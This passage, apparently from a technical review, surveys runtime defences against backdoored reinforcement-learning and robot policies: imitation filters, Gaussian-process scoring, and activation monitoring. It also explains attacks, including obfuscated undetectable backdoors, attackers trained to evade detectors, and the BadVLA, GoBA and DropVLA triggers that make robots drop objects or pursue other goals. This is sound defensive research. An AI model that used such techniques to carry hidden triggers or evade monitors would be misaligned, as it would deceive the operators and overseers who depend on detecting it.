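where $d$ is the VC dimension and $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. A defender can therefore detect backdoors reliably if they affect a much smaller share of inputs than $1/d$. In a very flexible class, the attacker can find $d$ inputs whose labels are all independent of each other and change only the label at the trigger. The altered function then looks as ordinary as the original.

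The detector that achieves this confidence is close to an imitation filter. It draws $m-1$ random inputs, labels them with the suspect function, learns a predictor from them and predicts the label of the input under test. It repeats this with fresh samples and raises an alarm if the majority prediction differs from the suspect function's output. The sample must be large enough to learn from but small enough that it usually contains no altered inputs. Christiano and colleagues set $m$ to about $1/(5\varepsilon)$, so each sample has at most a one in five chance of containing an altered input, and the majority outweighs the few predictors that learned from one. Their proof gives a failure probability of about $3d/m$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the function class. If a backdoor affects one input in 100,000, then $m$ is 20,000, and the detector fails at most 0.15% of the time when $d$ is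 10, but up to 15% of the time when $d$ is 1,000.

This detector needs only the suspect model's outputs, so black-box access is enough. In a filter, several surrogate policies, each trained on separate recordings, would vote instead.

The learning method in the proof takes exponential time, but an efficient one can replace it where one exists. A class is efficiently PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any function in it to any desired accuracy with high probability. Christiano and colleagues prove that every such class also has an efficient backdoor detector. The converse is false, since defence can be easier than learning. For decision trees with uniformly distributed inputs, a detector can raise an alarm when an input reaches an unusually deep leaf. The detector needs no examples and takes about as long to run as evaluating the tree once.

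Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient detector exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which covers roughly everything a computer can evaluate quickly. The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look like coin flips to anyone without its secret key. The attacker then prepares a special key that works everywhere except at the trigger, writes the wrong answer for the trigger into the program, and obfuscates the whole program. An efficient defender who has the complete program and the triggering input can do only negligibly better than guessing. The earlier result in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* concerned defenders who search for a backdoor without a triggering input, whereas this one covers runtime detection, where the defender has that input.

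The limit matters less for a policy that a copy can already imitate well. Nobody can learn a pseudorandom function from examples, so the defender would see a copy of one fail on the held-out clean episodes. Under the rules of the game, a copy that predicts well on new clean inputs will probably also predict the normal answer at a randomly drawn trigger.

### What sequential control changes

Real attackers choose their triggers rather than drawing them at random from normal inputs, and they usually choose something that never occurs in clean play. This keeps the recordings clean, but a copy's accuracy on clean inputs no longer guarantees that it will act correctly when the trigger appears.

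The theory also assumes independent samples and a single decision. Neighbouring frames of a game are almost identical, so a copy learns less from 200,000 steps across 1,000 episodes than it would from 200,000 independent examples. Each action also affects the next observation, so by the time a filter intervenes, harmful actions may have led the agent into situations that the clean recordings do not cover.

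Memory also makes a policy harder to copy. The backdoored policies of Wang and colleagues respond to a sequence of an opponent's moves, so the relevant input is the whole history of the episode. A function of histories can vary in more ways than a function of single observations, so a copy needs more recordings to learn it. Finally, an agent may have several equally good actions, whereas each input in the game has one normal label.

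Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for an AI system that learns by itself to cooperate during training but not afterwards. They find learning-based defences unsatisfying in that case, because a similar learning process produced the problem. This objection is weaker for a purchased policy with a planted backdoor, since the surrogate learns only from the policy's clean behaviour.

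### How imitation errors compound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that small imitation errors can build up over an episode. A surrogate policy learns from recordings of the situations that the original agent reaches. One mistake can take it to a situation the recordings do not cover, where it is more likely to make another.

Suppose the copy chooses a different action from the original on a share $\varepsilon$ of the steps in the original's episodes, and each step costs between 0 and 1. An episode of $T$ steps offers $T$ chances for a first mistake, and in the worst case each mistake ruins up to $T$ steps. This gives the bound that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate as

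$$
J(\text{copy}) \le J(\text{original}) + T^2\varepsilon,
$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost. With an error of 1% over 200 steps, the extra cost is at most $200^2 \times 0.01 = 400$ lost steps. An episode has only 200 steps to lose, so the bound says nothing. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) makes this explicit by writing the bound as the smaller of $T$ and $T^2\varepsilon$. To guarantee at most 10 lost steps, the copy's error would have to be 0.025%.

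Errors can compound badly in practice as well as in the bound. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem in which each prediction depends on the previous one, so a mistake persists until another mistake corrects it. With a 1% error rate over 200 steps, their formula gives about 76 expected mistakes, compared with two if errors did not compound.

A copy that acts only on flagged steps is less exposed, because during clean operation the original policy resumes at the next step. Ross and colleagues prove a smaller bound for this case, $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the largest loss one wrong action can cause if the original policy acts from then on, and $\varepsilon$ is the rate of wrong actions in the episodes that occur. For a filter, that rate is at most the false alarm rate, measured with the filter running. If the filter intervenes needlessly on 1% of 200 steps and each intervention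 loses at most five steps, the total loss is at most 10 steps instead of 400. The advantage disappears in a game like LavaWorld, where one wrong move can end the episode.

The copy stays in control for longer when a backdoor is triggered. If the backdoor is active for 20 steps, the quadratic formula gives $20^2 \times 0.01$, or four lost steps. This assumes that the copy's error is still 1% after the harmful actions have moved the agent off course. The backdoors of Wang and colleagues stay active once triggered, so the copy would have to stay in control until the episode ends.

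Later work suggests that the quadratic bound is often too pessimistic. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) relates the lost return to the number of recorded episodes instead of the error per step. It assumes that the original policy is deterministic, that the copy's architecture can represent it, and that one network handles all time steps. Under these assumptions, and with the logarithmic loss from step 2 above, the lost return grows only linearly with episode length when every step can earn a reward, and not at all when the total reward has a fixed limit. The paper also reports experiments in which trained agents were cloned at different episode lengths. The normalised lost return stayed flat in Walker2d, a simulated walking task, and fell slightly with length in the Atari game BeamRider.

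Continuous actions can be much harder to imitate. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that a smooth, deterministic copy can make errors that grow exponentially with episode length, even in a stable system where disturbances die out by themselves. On a system they built to be difficult, sending no control signal eventually worked better than any of the learned policies. These are worst-case results, and Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, showed no such growth. A defender should still test a copy over full episodes before trusting it to control a robot.

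Simchowitz and colleagues reduced the error by having the copy commit to four or eight actions at a time, a technique known as action chunking. This suits a step-by-step filter badly, because the copy would not react to new observations within a chunk. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), policies that choose a new action at every step, but base it on an earlier observation, performed about as well as chunked ones. A copy of this kind could still check every action.

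### Harmless disagreement

A copy can disagree with the suspect even when neither is wrong. Suppose an agent can pass an obstacle equally well on either side. The suspect passes on the left, but the copy ranks the right slightly higher. If one step in five offers such a choice, and the copy's top-ranked action differs from the suspect's action half the time, a strict comparison flags 10% of clean steps, or 20 false alarms in a 200-step episode. These false alarms can also do damage, since an agent that alternates between steering left and right may hit the obstacle.

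Policies that choose at random make the problem worse. If a policy picks three actions with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a perfect copy that makes its own random choice will pick a different action on 54% of steps.

The log-ratio score avoids most of these alarms because it measures how unlikely an action is under the copy, not whether the two choices match. Two equally likely actions both score zero. In the random policy above, the three actions score 0, 0.7 and 1.8, so a threshold of 2 flags none of them.

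But this tolerance makes the filter less sensitive. When the copy spreads its probability over many actions, a harmful one also gets a low score. Kazari and colleagues saw this in Tag, a pursuit game with five actions. In the opening steps, their predictors gave all five almost equal probability, so the scores looked normal with or without an attack, and detection took longer.

The score also depends on how well calibrated the copy's probabilities are. A network trained on too few episodes might assign a probability of 0.99 to passing on the right and 0.01 to passing on the left, so that passing on the left scores 4.6 even though it is harmless. Averaging the probabilities from several copies should help, because copies trained on different recordings are likely to favour different sides. With continuous actions, a copy trained to minimise squared error may average the two options and steer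 into the obstacle, which would make its replacement action worse than either choice in the recordings.

### Predicting a teammate's actions

Few studies, if any, have directly tested imitation filters on backdoored agents. The main runtime defences of 2026 model normal behaviour in other ways. Yu and colleagues use action statistics, and Guo and Huang use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. The closest evidence on learned action predictors comes from studies of attacks on teams of agents.

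In 2023, Kazari and colleagues tested their detector on two StarCraft II battles with teams of five and ten units, the game of Tag with three pursuers, and a foraging task in which five agents collect food on a grid. They trained the predictors on 20,000 normal episodes and then gave an attacker control of one agent. When the attack began at the first step of the ten-unit battle, which can last 150 steps, the detector caught it within 10 steps on average, with almost no false alarms.

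A teammate's point of view could also help defend against backdoors. A patch that an attacker adds to one agent's camera image does not appear in the teammate's observations, so it cannot affect the teammate's prediction. If the trigger is instead an opponent's unusual behaviour, the whole team may see it.

Kazari and colleagues also trained attackers to evade the detector, rewarding them both for reducing the team's reward and for keeping the compromised agent's actions predictable. In three of the four scenarios, these attackers could avoid detection only by doing less damage. In the foraging task, however, one did as much damage as an attacker trained without regard to the detector, and the detector caught it only about 20% of the time. Kazari and colleagues suggest that each agent's observations may reveal too little about the other agents, or that the task may need such precise coordination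 that a small change in behaviour ruins it. A copy that receives the suspect agent's own observations would avoid the first problem but not the second.

Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to continuous actions. Their network predicts a Gaussian distribution over the teammate's next action, with a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the parts of the action vary together. The score for an action $a$ is

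$$
z = -\tfrac{1}{2}(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu).
$$

If the predictions are right and the action has $k$ components, $z$ has a mean of $-k/2$ and a variance of $k/2$ in every situation. The detector can therefore use CUSUM, a standard test for a shift in an average. It keeps a running sum

$$
c_t = \max\left\{0,\; c_{t-1} + \frac{-k/2 - z_t}{\sqrt{k/2}} - w\right\}
$$

and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. The constant $w$ lets ordinary variation drain away. In a walking task called Multiwalker, $k$ is 4 and $w$ is 0.5, so a step that scores −6 adds 2.3 to the sum, and a step with the average score of −2 subtracts 0.5. One normal step therefore does not erase the evidence, as it does with the five-step gate in *BehaviorGuard*. A second sum catches agents whose actions are suspiciously close to the prediction.

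The table gives the team's average reward under each attack, with the detector's AUROC in brackets.

| Environment | No attack | Trained to do most damage | Random actions | Small changes to actions | Aware of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | −12.7 | −107.6 (0.996) | −75.6 (0.995) | −42.7 (0.674) | −96.9 (0.929) |
| Tag | 101.8 | 64.9 (0.993) | 68.1 (0.843) | 90.4 (0.653) | 65.1 (0.988) |
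| World Comm | 37.6 | 26.7 (0.995) | 30.4 (0.677) | 34.7 (0.884) | 27.8 (0.992) |
| Pistonball | 228.6 | 83.1 (0.999) | 202.1 (0.997) | 215.1 (0.581) | 95.5 (0.907) |

The detector did very well against the most damaging attacks. Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very limited impact can partly escape it, but their figures suggest that more damaging attacks can too. In World Comm, random actions did about two-thirds as much damage as the worst attack, and the detector's AUROC against them was only 0.677. In Multiwalker, small changes to the actions did about a third as much damage as the worst attack, with an AUROC of 0.674.

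When Kazari and colleagues treated the components of each action as independent, the AUROC against random actions in Tag fell from 0.84 to 0.53, so a copy of a robot's policy should predict the actions of all its joints together. In Pistonball, where agents see images, the predictors reused the image-processing layers of the agents' own policies. This was safe because the researchers had trained those policies themselves, but layers from an untrusted supplier's policy could carry part of the backdoor into the detector.

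### Comparing real and predicted frames

A defender can also compare the suspect policy with itself on two versions of the same moment. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, trained a network to predict the current game frame from earlier frames and actions. This makes it a surrogate model of the environment, not of the policy. At each step, the policy processes both the real frame $x_t$ and the predicted frame $\hat{x}_t$, and the detector adds up the differences between the two sets of action probabilities:

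$$
u_t = \sum_{a}\left|\pi(a \mid x_t) - \pi(a \mid \hat{x}_t)\right|
$$

If the score exceeds a threshold, the agent acts on the predicted frame instead.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man. For each game, they trained the frame predictor on a million frames from agents that took a random action 30% of the time, which exposed it to more varied situations than normal play would. The agents had no backdoor, and the attacks misled them with tiny changes to the pixels. In the detection tests, the attacker altered half the frames. The method detected successful attacks better than three detectors designed for single images, and it could still tell attacked periods from normal ones when attacks lasted 200 frames. Acting on the predicted frame preserved much of the agents' reward, whereas taking random actions after an alarm did not.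 In Pong, more accurate frame predictors gave better detection, so the method suits settings where the next frame is easy to predict.

The attacker in these tests did not know about the defence. Lin and colleagues also rely on the attacker having designed the pixel changes to fool the policy, which leaves the frame predictor mostly unaffected. This may not hold for a backdoor trigger. When a patch first appears, the predicted frame should not contain it, so the two sets of action probabilities should differ. If the patch stays on the screen, the predictor may carry it over from earlier frames like any other stationary object, and the policy would then respond to the trigger in both the real and predicted frames. The check is even less useful when the trigger is an opponent standing still, because an accurate prediction shows the same motionless opponent. A cloned policy could still disagree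 with the suspect policy in that case, since it has not learned the harmful response.

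## Gaussian process models of normal trajectories

A cloned policy outputs an action for any observation, even one unlike anything in the recordings it was trained on. A Gaussian process also gives an uncertainty for each prediction, and that uncertainty grows with distance from the data. *PolicyGuard*, by Guo and Huang, uses this uncertainty as its suspicion score, so a step is suspicious when little in the recordings resembles it.

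### Why the uncertainty grows

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It treats the function's values at any set of inputs as jointly Gaussian, and a kernel $k(x,x')$ sets how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. *PolicyGuard* uses the squared exponential kernel,

$$
k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),
$$

where $\ell$ is the length scale. Inputs much closer together than $\ell$ have a correlation near 1, and inputs several length scales apart have a correlation near 0.

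Once the function's values at some inputs are known, the uncertainty that remains at a new input $x$ is the posterior variance:

$$
\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}^{\top}K^{-1}\mathbf{k}
$$

The vector $\mathbf{k}$ contains the correlations between $x$ and the known inputs, and the matrix $K$ contains the correlations among those inputs. The first term is the variance before any data are observed, which is 1 for this kernel, and the second is the amount by which the data reduce it.

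Dive into Deep Learning's *Introduction to Gaussian Processes* works through a case with one known value. If that value has a correlation of 0.9 with the value at the new input, the posterior variance at the new input is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. With the squared exponential kernel, this variance depends on the distance between the two inputs.

| Distance in length scales | Correlation | Posterior variance |
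|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The variance levels off after about two length scales, so the score cannot distinguish a strange step from an extremely strange one. If the length scale is too long, triggered steps look familiar, and if it is too short, new but harmless steps also score near the maximum.

The posterior variance depends on where the known inputs are, not on the values observed there (*A Visual Exploration of Gaussian Processes*, Distill, 2019). In *PolicyGuard*, the observed values are rewards, so they affect the score only through what the model learns in training.

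### A model built to explain rewards

*PolicyGuard* takes its model from *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a paper on explaining agents. *EDGE* trained a model to predict the final reward from the whole episode, in order to identify the time steps that contributed most to the outcome. *PolicyGuard* fits this model to clean episodes.

1. The defender runs an agent in a clean test environment and records its observations, actions and final rewards.
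2. One network compresses each observation. It is a convolutional network for Atari frames and a small fully connected one for the MuJoCo contests.
3. A recurrent network reads the compressed observations and the actions in order. Its internal state $h_t$ summarises the episode up to and including step $t$.
4. Another small network turns the state after the last step into $e$, a summary of the whole episode.
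5. A Gaussian process takes $h_t$ and $e$ as inputs and produces one value per step. The model predicts the final reward from these values, and training adjusts all the parts together.

The kernel in step 5 is a sum of two squared exponential kernels:

$$
k = \alpha_1^2\,k_{\text{step}}(h_t, h'_s) + \alpha_2^2\,k_{\text{episode}}(e, e')
$$

The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are learned. Two steps are similar if the play leading up to them was similar, or if they belong to similar episodes. The episode term is included because episodes from one agent tend to fall into clusters.

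Yuan and colleagues use the same model in *SHINE* to identify the suspicious steps of failed episodes from each step's weight in the reward prediction. *PolicyGuard* uses only the variance, so it can learn from clean episodes alone.

An exact Gaussian process would be far too slow here. Guo and Huang fit the model to 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps, or as many as four million steps, and $K$ would have 16 trillion entries. They replace the recorded steps with a small set of learned reference points, called inducing points. Their published settings give 600 in one place and 100 for Atari in another. With inducing points $Z$, the variance at step $t$ becomes

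$$
\Sigma_t = k(x_t,x_t) - \mathbf{k}_t^{\top}K_Z^{-1}\mathbf{k}_t + \mathbf{k}_t^{\top}K_Z^{-1}S K_Z^{-1}\mathbf{k}_t ,
$$

where $x_t$ stands for the step's two summaries, $\mathbf{k}_t$ holds its correlations with the inducing points and $K_Z$ holds the correlations among them. The matrix $S$ describes the remaining uncertainty about the function's values at the inducing points.

The time needed to collect the recordings depends on the application. Four million steps take about 11 hours for a radio controller that acts every 10 milliseconds, but 46 days for a controller that acts once a second.

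### Borrowed futures

The episode summary $e$ requires a complete episode, and a runtime filter has to decide at step $t$. *PolicyGuard* fills the gap with pseudo-trajectories. It takes the real episode up to the current step and attaches the later part of a recorded clean episode:

$$
\tilde{X}^{(i)} = \left(x_1, \dots, x_t,\; \tilde{x}^{(i)}_{t+1}, \dots, \tilde{x}^{(i)}_T\right)
$$

Each $x$ is an observation with its action, and the tilde marks steps from recorded episode $i$. At step 50 of a 200-step game, every pseudo-trajectory has the same 50 real steps, followed by steps 51 to 200 of a different recorded episode. The model computes the variance at step 50 in each pseudo-trajectory.

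*PolicyGuard* combines these variances with the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. Suppose eight pseudo-trajectories give variances of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.45. The one badly matched pseudo-trajectory raises the ordinary mean to 0.09, while the interquartile mean is 0.04.

The join usually produces a sequence that could not occur in real play, since a ball may jump across the screen between steps 50 and 51. The harm is limited because the recurrent network processes steps in order, so $h_{50}$ is the same in every pseudo-trajectory and the borrowed later steps affect only the episode summary. That summary comes after up to 150 clean steps, which probably dilute any trace of a trigger at step 50. If so, most of the evidence about a single step must come from the step term of the kernel.

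Accuracy improved as Guo and Huang increased the number of pseudo-trajectories from 16, and was best above 64. The recurrent network must process every pseudo-trajectory again at each step. With 64 pseudo-trajectories, a 200-step episode requires about 1.3 million updates to the network's state for the borrowed future steps alone. The measured delay was still about 9% shorter than *SHINE*'s, but slightly longer than the delays of two simpler defences adapted from image classification.

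### The variance bound and the detection theorem

Guo and Huang support the method with two theorems. The first is a bound that Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Posterior Variance Analysis of Gaussian Processes with Application to Average Learning Curves*, proved for exact Gaussian processes. Suppose $n$ recorded steps lie within a distance $\rho$ of the step $x$, the kernel changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the observed values contain noise of variance $\sigma_n^2$. For a kernel with $k(x,x)=1$ and $\rho \le 1/L$,

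$$
\sigma^2(x) \le \frac{n\,(4L\rho - L^2\rho^2) + \sigma_n^2}{n\,(1+2L\rho) + \sigma_n^2}.
$$

With ten recorded steps within a tenth of a length scale and a noise variance of 0.1, the bound on the variance is 0.22. Lederer and colleagues also give a tighter bound for kernels that always decrease with distance, as this one does, and under it the variance is at most 0.02. Dense recordings along a line through the new step are enough to bring the variance to zero in the limit, even if the data don't surround the step in every direction. This helps when normal play occupies only a thin slice of the space of summaries.

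This upper limit on the variance near recorded data explains why familiar steps get low scores, but it does not guarantee that triggered steps get high ones. It also applies less directly to *PolicyGuard*'s approximation, because a correct but rare step can be close to several recordings and still far from every inducing point.

The second theorem concerns triggered steps. It assumes that the training episodes are clean, that the inducing points represent clean behaviour, and that the summary of a triggered step is farther from its nearest inducing point than the summary of a clean step is, by some margin $\delta > 0$. It concludes that

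$$
\mathbb{E}[u(\text{triggered})] > \mathbb{E}[u(\text{clean})],
$$

where $u$ is the combined score. The last assumption already contains most of the conclusion, since the score was chosen because it rises with distance.

The proof also has a gap. It moves from the nearest inducing point to all of them, then infers that lower correlation with every inducing point means higher variance. In a small counterexample, two inducing points lie at (0, 0) and (0.5, 0), with a length scale of 1 and no remaining uncertainty about their values. A clean step at (0.25, 1) is 1.03 from each and has a variance of 0.63. A triggered step at (−1.1, 0) is farther from both, at 1.1 and 1.6, but its variance is only 0.51. The triggered step is in line with the two inducing points, which together predict its value better than that of the clean step off to the side.

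When triggered steps are many length scales away, their variance approaches the maximum and the conclusion holds. Even then, a higher average score is weak evidence of a low false alarm rate, because the scores of normal and triggered steps can overlap heavily.

### Do triggered steps land far from clean ones?

The distances in these theorems are between the network's summaries, not between raw observations. A network that has never seen a trigger might give a triggered step almost the same summary as a normal one.

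van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, call this feature collapse. They trained image classifiers that combine a neural network with a Gaussian process on photographs of objects, then tested whether the uncertainty could pick out images of house numbers. Two existing methods, with an ordinary network, reached AUROCs of 0.498 and 0.876. After the researchers switched to a network constrained to preserve distances roughly, both reached about 0.96. The first method classified 93.6% of ordinary test images correctly while its uncertainty did no better than chance. A defender therefore can't validate *PolicyGuard*'s model by checking how well it predicts reward.

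The cause is in dispute. van Amersfoort and colleagues blame the training objective, which balances fit to the data against a penalty on complexity. They argue that the fit term settles at a constant, after which the network can reduce the penalty by pushing all its summaries together. In *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025) answer an earlier paper that made the same argument by showing that a second term measuring fit remains in the objective and counteracts this effect. They add that if the argument were right, ordinary Gaussian processes would produce almost straight lines, but these models don't. Wilson and colleagues agree, however, that deep kernel models can overfit and that results depend on how they are trained, and they don't dispute the measured failures.

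Guo and Huang's published architecture includes no distance-preserving constraint. Their training target may also do little to make the network keep unusual steps apart. In Pong, *EDGE* uses only the result of the last step as the reward, so an agent that wins almost every clean episode produces nearly identical labels. However, plots of the summaries in the appendix show triggered steps in separate clusters from the clean steps and inducing points. This directly supports the assumption, but only for the triggers tested.

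### Detection results

The tests covered three Atari games with a patch trigger and four MuJoCo contests in which the opponent's actions were the trigger. For each game, Guo and Huang drew 10,000 observation–action pairs, half from normal agents and half from backdoored ones. The triggered pairs came only from the first four steps after activation.

| Game | Trigger | *PolicyGuard* AUROC | *SHINE* AUROC |
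|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Patch | 0.857 | 0.811 |
| Breakout | Patch | 0.869 | 0.817 |
| Space Invaders | Patch | 0.842 | 0.829 |
| Run to Goal (ants) | Opponent | 0.766 | 0.781 |
| Run to Goal (humans) | Opponent | 0.895 | 0.789 |
| You Shall Not Pass | Opponent | 0.896 | 0.802 |
| Sumo | Opponent | 0.881 | 0.816 |

*PolicyGuard* averaged 0.856 on patches, second to STRIP, a defence from image classification that scored 0.900. STRIP does not apply to opponent triggers, and it needs the agent's action probabilities, while *PolicyGuard* needs only the chosen actions.

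Because *SHINE* uses the same underlying model, this is close to a test of variance against step importance, and variance did better in six of the seven games. The comparison is not entirely fair to *SHINE*, because Guo and Huang withheld the triggered episodes it was designed to learn from, although they did give it complete episodes.

A detector with an AUROC near 0.86 still makes many errors. In a separate test against a newer attack, Q-Incept, *PolicyGuard* caught 75% of triggered steps in Pong while flagging 10% of clean ones.

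Two features of the test make the figures harder to apply to a deployed filter. First, the clean pairs came from normal agents, whereas a filter has to recognise the clean steps of a backdoored agent. If backdoor training changes an agent's ordinary play, part of the measured AUROC could come from telling the two agents apart. Second, the model was fitted to different agents from those tested. This suggests that it can transfer between agents playing the same game, but a buyer with a single policy would fit the model to that policy instead.

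Second, triggers appeared early. Each step had a 20% chance of starting one, so about nine in ten began within the first ten steps. If the clean pairs came from whole episodes, the test was comparing openings with later play, which could raise or lower the AUROC. Openings vary little between episodes, which lowers the model's variance on them, but they also make up a small part of the recordings, so they may lie far from any inducing point.

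### Backdoors written as program code

In the most distinctive experiment, Guo and Huang wrote the backdoor as a program instead of training it into a network. The program runs a normal policy and switches to a harmful one when the trigger appears. This switch would be obvious in the code, but a customer with black-box access can't see the code, so this simpler attack is as well hidden from them as a learned backdoor.

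The table gives average AUROCs, with a dash where a method does not apply. Neural Cleanse and SCALE-UP are two more defences from image classification.

| Method | Patch, learned | Patch, coded | Opponent, learned | Opponent, coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PolicyGuard* | 0.856 | 0.868 | 0.859 | 0.878 |
| *SHINE* | 0.819 | 0.826 | 0.796 | 0.810 |
| STRIP | 0.900 | 0.482 | – | – |
| SCALE-UP | 0.841 | 0.476 | – | – |
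| Neural Cleanse | 0.714 | 0.500 (black-box version) | – | – |
| *PolicyCleanse* | – | – | 0.718 | 0.503 |

Four of the baselines dropped to chance-level performance. They search for a trigger or examine how the policy responds to altered inputs, and a program branch produces no gradual response to follow. *PolicyGuard* and *SHINE* model the episodes themselves, so they do not depend on how the harmful action was produced.

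In this test, the clean steps of a coded backdoor come from an ordinary policy, with no side effects of backdoor training. Since the AUROC did not fall, the main scores probably did not come from differences between normal and backdoored agents in ordinary play.

### Sensitivity to triggers and noise

Changing the trigger had little effect on detection, which stayed consistent for patches from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels. With opponent triggers of 5 to 20 steps, Guo and Huang report AUROCs above 0.85 in You Shall Not Pass and in Run to Goal with ants. The Run to Goal result is hard to reconcile with the 0.766 for the same game in the main results, and they do not explain the difference.

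When Guo and Huang added random noise to the observations, detection held up to a noise magnitude of 0.2 and then dropped sharply. Detection was steadier in Pong and Breakout than in the two contests tested, which Guo and Huang attribute to the convolutional network used for images. A drop is expected with a distance-based score, because noise also moves clean steps away from the recordings. On a real robot, a dirty lens or a failing sensor could therefore look like an attack.

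These experiments measure only detection. *PolicyGuard* does not provide a replacement action, which Guo and Huang list as a limitation. They suggest using safe default actions or combining the method with *SHINE*. They also examined how quickly a filter would have to act. Their backdoored agents typically failed only after at least seven consecutive harmful steps in Atari and ten in MuJoCo. An alarm on the fourth step would leave at least three more steps in Atari and six in MuJoCo before the usual point of failure, but no experiment tested whether a different action could still prevent it.

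## Monitoring the policy's internal activity

A filter that monitors actions can raise an alarm only once the policy proposes something unusual. A defender who can inspect the network while it runs can also monitor its activations, the numbers each layer computes in turning an observation into an action. A trigger can change the action only by first changing some of these numbers, so an alarm based on them may come before any harm is visible. It may also catch attacks in which the actions never look unusual. For example, a robot that picks up the wrong object makes much the same movements as one that picks up the right object, so no single movement reveals the mistake.

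Black-box access is not enough for this kind of monitoring. The mobile operator with a proprietary xApp, for example, could not use it.

### Triggers that look like part of the game

Researchers became interested in activations partly because defences that clean the observation can miss in-distribution triggers. Such a trigger combines things the agent regularly sees in a way that almost never occurs unless an attacker arranges it. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) used a single missing tile in Breakout, where the player knocks tiles out of a wall with a ball. Gaps in the wall are normal, but the rules of the game would not produce this one. An existing method that projects each observation onto patterns found in clean play removed a white square in the corner of the screen but left the missing tile in place,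 and the agent's score did not recover.

Vyas and colleagues then looked for traces of a trigger inside the network. They moved from Breakout to a version of LavaWorld in which the trigger was a cross of lava squares. They trained a clean agent and a backdoored one, and both succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 trigger-free episodes. Many of the 256 neurons in the network that chose the actions behaved differently when the cross was in view than when the goal was.

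Their detector is very simple.

1. Record the activations of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes.
2. Give each neuron a lower and an upper limit, such as the 2nd and 98th percentiles of its recorded values.
3. In a new episode, count the activations that fall outside their limits, and flag the episode if the count is too high.

With limits at the 2nd and 98th percentiles, the best version flagged 92% of triggered episodes and 3% of clean ones. The highest AUROC is 0.98 in the paper's results section but 0.96 in its introduction.

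These figures are somewhat optimistic because Vyas and colleagues tried 720 settings (nine pairs of limits with 80 count thresholds each), and a defender with no triggered episodes would not know which to choose. The choice of limits matters little, since most of the nine pairs had an AUROC above 0.95, but the defender still has to set the count threshold. If only 1% of episodes contained a trigger, even the best version would raise about three false alarms for each correct one.

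The experiment also does not show whether the detector responds to the backdoor or just to an unusual sight, because a cross of lava might push a clean agent's neurons outside their limits too. Running the detector on the clean agent would show how much of the signal comes from the backdoor. The researchers did not test the detector on the missing Breakout tile, so it is unknown whether activations reveal the trigger that defeated the cleaning method.

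*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors*, a post on the blog Bentham's Gaze, suggests that an alarm in a self-driving car could hand control to the human driver. The published detector classifies whole episodes, so it would first have to work from a running count. It would also have to be fast, because the 1,000 triggered episodes supplied 3,219 samples, which suggests that the cross was in view for only about three steps before the agent reached the lava.

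### Backdoors in robot policies

Most newer work on internal monitoring concerns vision-language-action (VLA) policies. These learn mainly by imitating human demonstrations rather than from rewards, so strictly speaking they are not reinforcement learning agents. But they pose the same control problem in deployment, because each action changes the scene the policy observes next, and an early mistake affects everything that follows. At each query, a VLA policy typically returns a short sequence of actions. Each action contains seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it.

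The policy contains a transformer, the type of network that also underlies large language models. It divides the camera image into patches and represents each patch, and each piece of the written instruction, as a list of numbers called a token. Each layer then updates every token, drawing on the other tokens in varying proportions known as attention. A monitor can read both the tokens and the attention.

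Most of the test cases come from three attacks, which affect the robot in very different ways. *BadVLA* (2025) makes the robot fail by causing its movements to stop making sense when a trigger appears. The trigger may be a coloured patch, a red mug or a red stick. The attack trains the network to separate its internal features for triggered images from those for clean images.

*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents GoBA, an attack that gives the robot a different goal. When told to put a can of soup in a basket, the robot instead picks up a box with a toxic warning label, which is both the trigger and the target, and puts it on the right side of the table. The openly available policies π0 and OpenVLA completed the attacker's goal in 97.0% and 58.4% of triggered runs, respectively. OpenVLA tried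 but failed in most of its other triggered runs.

*DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) hijacks a single action. The robot carries out its task normally until the trigger appears, then opens its gripper and drops what it is holding. In simulation this worked in about 99% of runs, and the gripper began to open 7 to 9 milliseconds after the trigger. On a real arm it worked in only 20% of 200 trials. Xu and colleagues link the lower rate to the camera's movement, which shifted the trigger to parts of the image where the policy had not learned to respond to it.

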